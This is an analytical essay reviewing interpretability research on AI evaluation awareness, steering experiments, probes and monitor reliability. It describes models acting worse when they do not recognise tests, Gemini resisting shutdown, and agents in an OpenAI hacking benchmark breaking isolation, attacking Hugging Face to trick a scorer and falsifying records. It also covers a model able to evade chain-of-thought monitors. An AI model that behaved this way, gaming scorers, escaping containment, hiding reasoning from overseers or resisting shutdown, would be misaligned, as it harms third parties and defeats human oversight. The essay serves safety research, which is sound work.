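amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

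With α set to 1, the amplified model described situations as tests more often and sooner, including one that the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had treated as real. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may have had some suspicion even when it didn't mention any.

They then took 14 vectors that seemed related to the model's suspicion that it was being tested, ten from SAE features and four from pairs of contrasting prompts, and subtracted them one at a time. Every vector made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors, but was 1–5% or zero with most of the others, so the commonly quoted figure of about 8% comes from the top of the range. The effect also depended heavily on the test.

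| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without any steering, Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement and that the model had also become better behaved in other ways. Google DeepMind went further than these results support when it said that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness". If recognising tests were the whole explanation, you would expect steering to bring the sabotage rate much closer to 40%, unless it removed only a little of the awareness. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 also supports Anthropic's conclusion,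 because with steering it misbehaved more than the final version, and sometimes more than Sonnet 4.

The steered model did not seem to be carrying out a plan of its own. In longer audits, it mostly complied with harmful instructions or followed the scenario's cues. Anthropic notes that strategic deception isn't needed to explain this, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

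### Whether steering exposed the misbehaviour or caused it

The vectors may have removed something like ethical caution along with the model's suspicion that it was being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the results as exactly what you would expect if that suspicion had been making the model behave well. But you would expect the same results if the vectors had also removed ethical caution.

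Anthropic's main check was to subtract ten random SAE features at the same strength. None of them produced a misaligned action, so the misbehaviour wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. The chosen vectors may still have carried ethical content. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because its contrasting prompts never mention good or bad conduct, but says it can't rule it out. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual for a Claude model that misbehaves in these tests. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have damaged its reasoning somewhat.

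The researchers also collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version without steering it, which avoids the problem. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four suspicion-related features predicted whether the model would misbehave, but explained only a small part of the variation. So awareness probably affected behaviour without appearing in the text.

Results on another model make the confounder look more serious. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports an attempt to repeat four of the steering strategies from Anthropic's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Only the contrast between fiction and reality replicated, and it changed awareness and harmfulness together. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but reduced harm at every steering strength. How much misbehaviour appears when researchers suppress awareness can therefore depend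 a lot on the vector they choose.

A cleaner check needs a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Hua and colleagues built. They trained it to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it thinks someone is evaluating it. It treats any contact with one fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. When the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in ordinary use, it wrote fewer type hints.

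Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so there is no obvious reason why a vector that merely made the model less scrupulous would remove them. The experiment is good evidence that steering can recover a model's behaviour outside tests, but it can't show that the vectors Anthropic used on a different model were free of side effects. The LessWrong post *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* found that Hua's models normally mention nearly all of their awareness in their reasoning. They left a significant amount unstated only when told to answer immediately, so they are a limited test of methods for models that recognise tests without saying so.

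### Awareness that doesn't appear in the text

Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness was easy to notice because the model often wrote about it. Anthropic declined to report full results from one set of tests for its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. Haiku had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios as tests, and the company expected that the model was also aware in cases where it didn't say so.

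The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation, as Donnelly and colleagues recount from the Opus 4.6 system card. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. If the later answers reflected what each model had recognised at the time, Opus 4.5 mentioned about 88% of the evaluations it recognised (11.0/12.5) and Opus 4.6 about 5% (2.3/45.5). These ratios are rough because the question itself may have prompted the recognition. Still, a developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

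The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a more recent case of a model acting on its awareness that it was being tested without revealing that awareness in its chain of thought. After Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release, and *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos system card, lists analyses of the model's internals. Developers have therefore changed their practice, but this doesn't by itself show that the analyses can reliably detect awareness the model leaves unstated.

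Donnelly and colleagues tested this directly, though on a model they had trained for the purpose. They taught Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label to check their detectors against. They built the detectors on the original model, so the detectors couldn't learn what the sign meant, and took readings before the sign appeared. The table shows each detector's score for separating responses with the sign from those without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

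| Detector | Real users' chats | Hard reasoning questions | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten probes | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best Jacobian lens reading | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best activation-oracle reading | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| A probe from Hua's prompts | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |

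EvalAwareBench and Triggers are collections of prompts for studying evaluation awareness, and most of the detectors did little better than guessing on at least one of them. The scores in the first three rows are also inflated, because each row shows the best of several versions. The high scores on the reasoning questions may mean little, since at some positions a detector could do nearly as well by checking whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make".

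The last row shows that a vector that can steer a behaviour may not be able to detect it. Adding that row's vector to the activations on prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, raised the rate of section signs from 5.0% to 40.8%, but the same vector had a median score of 0.485 as a detector. Pushing activations hard along a direction can change what a model does even if their normal variation along that direction doesn't track the model's awareness. Anthropic's success at steering Sonnet 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that the company could use the same vectors as monitors.

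Steering also left much of the model's evaluation awareness in place. On general-knowledge questions, the model used the sign 99.7% of the time, and steering it towards ordinary use reduced this only to 90.6%. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced it to 0.1%, but auditors can hardly count on a frontier model to believe them. If Anthropic's vectors were similarly incomplete, Sonnet 4.5 might misbehave more often outside tests than the steered results suggest, but if the vectors had side effects, it might misbehave less. The 8% is therefore not a good estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in real use.

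The study is limited as evidence about scheming because the section sign mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, not whether it looked like a trap. The original Qwen model had remarked on the evaluator's intent in 14% of HarmBench prompts, but the trained model used the sign in only 5%. In the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 suspected a trap, and the study gave these detectors little chance to show they could find that kind of suspicion. Exam questions should be the easier case, though, so the poor scores are still discouraging.

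Researchers also disagree about how much recognising a test changes behaviour. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports that inserting or removing remarks about being tested only slightly changed the answers of eight open-weight reasoning models. But Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found, in work Bharadwaj summarises on the Alignment Forum, that such remarks make models look safer than they are. The experiments covered different models and tests, and the results for Sonnet 4.5 alone ranged from no effect to 9%, so there may be no general answer.

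### Motives that models write down

Misbehaviour is much easier to investigate when the model's chain of thought suggests a reason for it. In Google DeepMind's shutdown study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought suggested that it resisted shutdown because it was confused about priorities. A clearer instruction stopped the resistance, which supports that explanation, since a confused model should comply once its priorities are clarified, while a model determined to keep running has less reason to. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a scheming model might also comply when open resistance would look bad. The same clarification also didn't always work on the Codex models that Palisade tested.

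A far more serious incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which many tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days investigating why.

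METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited chains of thought. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, but when the investigators' AI tools picked one main motive for each, it was the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier records for roughly 30%.

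The agents often acknowledged that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of the agents did.

Google DeepMind had recommended this sort of post-incident investigation to interpretability researchers, but METR had to rely on what the agents had written at the time. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't have fully followed the Gemini study's method. Nobody could change the model's instructions to see whether it still joined the attack, or examine its activations as it decided.

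METR also had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first AI analyst didn't explicitly call this deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have. It also had no time to check the table of motives in detail.

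Even with these problems, the main finding is probably right. Hundreds of agents gave similar reasons, and their messages and actions fit those reasons. The exact percentages are much less certain.

### When there is less to read

METR's investigation depended on models that wrote down incriminating thoughts, and OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, does this less. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the model's system card as reporting a fall in monitorability, the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and found Astra significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

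OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows that the model can do this but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

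OpenAI is therefore in a position a bit like Anthropic's with Sonnet 4.5, with a model that behaves better on tests but is harder to check. The improvement may well be real, but how reassuring it is depends on whether the tests measure the model's actions or rely on its account of them.

Part of the concern is how Astra computes its answers. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that it uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until models' reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to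 lead efforts to set an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

The advice to start with the simplest method has usually meant reading the chain of thought. This worked for Gemini and for the Hugging Face attack, and it may still work for many of Astra's mistakes. For models that write down less of their reasoning, pragmatic researchers will have to rely more on activations. But the activation-based detectors that Donnelly and colleagues tested were unreliable even at recognising a model's response to exam questions.

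### Detectors without an answer key

Researchers also lack ground truth for testing probes for strategic deception. They need confirmed cases in which a model misled people for reasons of its own. Telling a model to lie doesn't produce such cases, because the model is only following an instruction, and training it to lie raises the same problems as the auditing games.

To be 95% confident that a detector catches more than 90% of such cases, researchers would need to see it catch about 29 in a row. A detector that caught only 90% would still catch 28 in a row with probability 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052. The cases would also have to be independent, and hundreds of agents sharing ideas during one attack are far from independent.

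False alarms need equally careful measurement. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million conversations, 100 of them deceptive, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. The probe could still help choose which conversations to examine closely, as Nanda recommends, but investigators would then have to work out what the model was doing. That can be hard even with full access to the model, which Anthropic had for Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't rule out that the vectors it used had caused the misbehaviour.

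### Whether anyone has detected scheming

Researchers did not detect a competent schemer in any of these cases. Anthropic used a pragmatic white-box method to show that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, a real problem that nobody had planted in the model. But a schemer also needs a hidden goal, and Anthropic found no evidence of one. Gemini seems to have been confused, and it disabled the script openly.

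The Hugging Face attack comes closest. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended, and they worked hard to make cheating look legitimate. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record, though all of these were small and obvious experiments. By a broad definition that is scheming, but the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. In his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They wanted to pass a test. Nothing in the investigation points to a longer-term aim, although METR did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

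The agents also stated their intentions plainly in reasoning that they apparently didn't expect the scorer to read, which is how the investigators could identify their motives. If the agents had kept their intentions out of that reasoning, METR would have had to infer them from messages and actions, without a working copy of the main model to test.

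## Which dangers interpretability research covers

The simplest version of the charge of neglect is that perhaps nobody has caught an AI that schemes competently because few researchers are looking for one. Someone could check this by counting how much interpretability research addresses each danger.

### What the published maps count

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* comes closest to such a count. It sorts roughly 700 links, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025, into research agendas, 14 of them in interpretability. Nearly all of those 14 are defined by method. The writers spent about two hours on each entry. For each agenda, they guessed which problems it would affect if it succeeded, choosing from a list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple.

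By those guesses, 10 of the 14 agendas would help with goals that generalise badly to new situations, and 6 would help stop a superintelligence from fooling its human supervisors. None would help with plans too complex for people to understand. AI safety as a whole looks similar. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists 29 agendas addressing badly generalised goals, 26 addressing fooled supervisors and none addressing incomprehensible plans.

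The zero probably overstates the gap. Dalrymple's item covers only plans for getting the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI, a narrower topic than superhuman cognition in general. And the review's entry on extracting latent knowledge mentions supervising models on tasks that people can't verify.

The tags are also a poor guide to individual papers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* tags sparse coding, the agenda that includes SAEs, as relevant to fooled supervisors, but none of the 44 outputs it lists under that agenda mentions deception, scheming or hidden goals in its title. Lie and deception detectors have no tag at all, though they are obviously relevant.

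The staff estimates are also hard to use. The largest is 100 to 200 full-time equivalents, for reverse engineering. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and the same estimate, so adding up the entries would count some people twice.

The review also leaves out misuse and, by its own account, mostly covers "legible work on legible problems". That focus seriously limits its use for testing the streetlight critique, because the review is most likely to miss the work that critics want more of. Its coverage also ends the day before Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, so it can't show whether that change altered what researchers study.

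Other classifications of research are even less useful for this purpose. Barez and colleagues organise their review mainly by method and describe six research orientations, including pragmatic, ambitious and automated interpretability. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* treats mechanistic interpretability as one research area among others, such as privacy and distributional shift. None of these classifications counts interpretability papers by the danger they address.

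Counting interpretability papers by the danger they address would be feasible. The *Shallow Review* already groups some tests of model behaviour this way, with 13 outputs on deception, 9 on deliberate underperformance and 7 on scheming. Someone could draw 200 interpretability papers at random and record which danger, if any, each one tested a method on. If 5% of papers dealt with superhuman cognition, the sample should contain about 10 of them, compared with about 2 if 1% did. That difference would usually be enough to distinguish a small area from a nearly empty one.

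### Methods against dangers

Without such a count, the table below gives this report's own reading of the studies described so far. "Direct" means researchers tested the method on the danger itself rather than on a planted or simulated version. Harmful requests count as direct even if a researcher wrote them, because the model faces the same request either way. "Indirect" means researchers used a planted version, a substitute, or one component of the danger, such as evaluation awareness for scheming. "None found" means none of these studies ran either kind of test. The table shows only whether someone ran a test, and many of the methods tested did badly.

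| | Scheming | Hidden objectives | Superhuman cognition | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and similar ways of reading activations | Indirect: evaluation awareness | Indirect: planted secrets | Indirect: chess concepts (described below) | Direct: harmful requests |
| Steering | Indirect: evaluation awareness | Indirect: planted behaviours | None found | Direct: refusal of harmful requests |
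| Auditing | Indirect: planted underperformance | Indirect: planted objectives | Indirect: an auditor weaker than the model | None found |
| Circuits | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Analysis of reasoning models | Direct: the Hugging Face attack | None found | None found | None found |

A wider search would probably fill some of the nine empty cells, especially for circuits. Only three cells are direct, and two of those are for misuse, where researchers can collect as many harmful requests as they like and know how the model should respond. The third is METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose behavior counts as scheming only by a broad definition. The investigation doesn't count towards hidden objectives because the agents wrote down their objectives.

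If the streetlight critique is right, we would expect roughly this pattern, with the most direct tests where answers are easiest to check. But the critique was meant particularly for pragmatic research, and the emptiest row is for circuits, the main unit of ambitious work. Ambitious researchers can reply that they are building general understanding first and will apply it to particular dangers later. That is reasonable, but it means a lack of tests on a danger doesn't by itself show that researchers are neglecting it.

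Superhuman cognition and misuse each have three empty cells, but misuse has two direct tests and superhuman cognition has none. Hidden objectives also have no direct test, because when an objective arises by accident, nobody has a known correct answer to check results against.

### What pragmatic researchers put first

Nanda describes his team's choice of problems as a series of filters. The team starts with everything it could do to help AGI go well, keeps what seems to be on the critical path, and then keeps what interpretability researchers are comparatively good at.

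Google DeepMind's companion post lists three main ways interpretability can help: determining whether a harmful act came from scheming or confusion, filling gaps in other safety work, and preventing a possibly misaligned model from doing serious damage. The team also hopes to use models' internals to influence training. These priorities concern scheming much more than misuse, but the team thinks better probes could help prevent catastrophic misuse and has found that working on near-term misuse is good practice for monitoring.

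The post has no research area devoted to superhuman cognition. It comes closest in a footnote, which suggests that a monitor using a model's own activations might detect a subtle plan that a weaker model reading the outputs would miss. The filter for comparative advantage might explain the omission, since interpretability researchers may have no special advantage on a problem that nobody knows how to approach. One team can sensibly leave such a problem to others, but nobody will work on it if every team does the same.

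The team calls research on reasoning models "extremely neglected" and says the field is "dropping the ball", since most tools still examine one token at a time.

Google DeepMind gives the example of a model solving a maths problem. The model spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach, writes "Wait", finds its mistake, and tries something else. It reaches an answer after 40 more sentences and checks it before replying. A circuit for the final answer might show only that the model copied it from its reasoning, when the hard part could have been finding the mistake, choosing the new approach or carrying it out. A later layer can also affect which word the model writes, and every layer then processes that word at the next step. This conflicts with an assumption behind attribution graphs, which trace influence back through the layers as if a later layer couldn't affect an earlier one.

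The team has supervised work that instead treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. Researchers stop the model just before a sentence, let it continue 100 times, and record how often it gets the right answer. They do the same from just after the sentence:

importance = P(correct | reasoning including the sentence) − P(correct | reasoning up to the sentence)

Suppose the model answers correctly in 30 of 100 continuations that start just before "Wait", and in 75 of 100 that start just after. The sentence raises the chance of success by about 45 percentage points, give or take 12. The method can therefore identify a few decisive sentences, but it would work poorly on reasoning in which many sentences each matter a little.

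Researchers could study a danger by measuring how often the model takes a harmful action instead of how often it is correct. This would work well for an action the model takes in a third of its attempts. If the model takes the action once in 10,000 attempts, 100 continuations have only about a 1% chance of including it, so researchers would need to start from a transcript in which the model had already misbehaved.

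### Learning from a system that is better than people

The standard experiment on extracting superhuman knowledge involves chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used but top players didn't, and teach those ideas to people.

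AlphaZero considers many possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. The researchers assumed that it prefers the chosen sequence because some concept is more present there, and that the concept corresponds to a direction *v* in its activations. They looked for the sparsest *v* that satisfied

*v·a*(chosen sequence) ≥ *v·a*(rejected sequence)

at every step, and reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. They searched only positions in which a strong version of AlphaZero disagreed with a considerably weaker one, since these were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.

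Many of the resulting directions were familiar ideas, or applied to only one position. To remove them, the researchers first checked whether each concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and testing it on new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games didn't represent those concepts consistently better than human games did. About 1.7% of the candidates passed both tests (0.024 × 0.729).

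Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles and attempted a new set. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

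All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the study describes no comparison group that attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The players might have improved because the second set was easier, or because they had become used to the kind of move the test rewarded.

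The players' comments make it more plausible that they learned something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn near its own king to gain space, although players normally learn to keep the king safe. The grandmaster solving it chose a different plan. After seeing AlphaZero's plan, the grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural" but explained how it would work. On new puzzles about the same concept, this player's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

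A grandmaster didn't learn another concept, about valuing space over material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed a finer point of the plan, then rejected the right move in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

Experts could learn at least some of a superhuman system's concepts from a few examples, which is encouraging for safety. But the researchers deliberately kept the concepts that were easiest to teach. A dangerous plan might depend on the ones they discarded, though many of those were probably noise or already familiar. Their method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction.

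Chess is also an unusually easy case because a strong program can check any move. The study counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is sensible when AlphaZero is a much better player and has no reason to mislead anyone. People checking a powerful AI's plan for a new laboratory would first need to know whether to agree with it. A scheming AI could teach them true and useful ideas that made a harmful plan look sound.

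Recent writing has described this problem more than it has tested solutions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still uses AlphaZero as its example of learning from superhuman models. Separately, it says that the problem of showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is largely unsolved, even when the weights are public.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that an AI's explanation of a discovery should let people solve problems or design experiments they couldn't before. This is a stricter version of what the grandmasters did. It would be a good test of whether people understood the discovery, but they could pass it without learning anything about the AI's goals.

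*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers should look for stable concepts that affect a model's behaviour but don't correspond to any human concept. A probe can't easily find these, because someone has to label examples of the concept first. The paper also considers how people should act if they can control and verify an AI before they understand it. That possibility matters because people can sometimes check a result, such as a protein structure, without following the reasoning behind it.

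### Practising with a weaker reader

Under Google DeepMind's idea, only a weaker model would read the stronger model's outputs, so researchers would have to learn about the stronger model from its internals and the weaker model's reports.

This has the great advantage that someone can open the outputs afterwards and check. Suppose researchers have to identify which of a model's plans contain a deliberate flaw. To use invented numbers, they get 60% right with only the weaker model's help, 75% when they can also examine activations, and 90% when they can read everything. The tools have then recovered half of what the restriction took away:

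(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

A tool that scores near zero on this measure would be a poor candidate for overseeing a superhuman system. A high score would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the researchers might recognise a familiar idea in the activations, and they couldn't count on that with a superhuman system.

The study of models that kept secrets came close to this set-up because its auditor was a smaller model than the one it investigated. But the auditor could read the other model's replies, and the secrets were single words or simple facts, so it needed little ability to understand them.

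Chess could supply the unfamiliar reasoning that this proposal lacks. Researchers could train a superhuman chess program to play a losing plan in certain rare positions, then ask strong players to find the fault from the program's internals and its explanations. They could check the players' answers against the original program. The usual doubts about whether results from planted faults carry over would apply, but the players would be examining reasoning they couldn't follow unaided.

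### When waiting becomes neglect

Google DeepMind thinks AI developers will probably move to models that reason in vectors instead of words, because a vector can hold much more information than a token. This would break chain-of-thought monitoring, so the team gives high priority to working out how interpretability could replace it, for instance by translating the vectors back into language. But the team mostly proposes to wait, because it doesn't know which of today's experimental designs resemble the ones developers will eventually use.

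Waiting is sensible if early work would be wasted and there will be enough time later. Let *S* be the number of years until a good proxy appears, *L* the number of years it then takes to develop a reliable tool, and *T* the number of years until developers widely deploy the new models. Waiting leaves people without a tool for

*S* + *L* − *T* years

if that number is positive. If a good proxy appears in two years, the tool takes another two, and deployment is three years away, there will be a year in which nobody can read the models' reasoning. Starting now on imperfect proxies would close the gap if it taught researchers enough to halve *L*. It would achieve nothing if the lessons didn't carry over.

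The team itself thinks that some of the lessons would probably carry over, and that the field is so early that studying any model of this type would be instructive. That is a reason to do a little work now and more once the designs settle, rather than to leave the subject alone.

The case for waiting has also weakened since December 2025, because GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which are a step towards reasoning without text. Astra still writes out a chain of thought, so it isn't a complete example of reasoning in vectors. Outside researchers can't inspect Astra, but they could train small looped models of their own, and they now have more reason to think the design matters.

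Deferring work on a problem becomes neglect when nobody has said what should end the delay, or when that condition has been met and the work still doesn't start. Google DeepMind implies that the work should start once researchers can tell which models are good proxies, but doesn't say how they would know this or who should check. Naming a sign in advance would help, such as the first widely used model that does most of its reasoning without text. Even that might come too late, because *T* would already be zero and the tool would still take *L* years to develop.

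Waiting for a better proxy is also less harmful for one team than for a whole field. If five groups study models that reason in vectors, a sixth loses little by working on something else, because it can learn from the others once a better proxy arrives. But if all six wait, there will be no earlier work to learn from.

Poor proxies are a weaker excuse for neglecting superhuman cognition. Chess programs have been better than any person for decades, and their moves are easy to check. Researchers could already use these programs to test whether auditors can find a fault in reasoning they can't follow.
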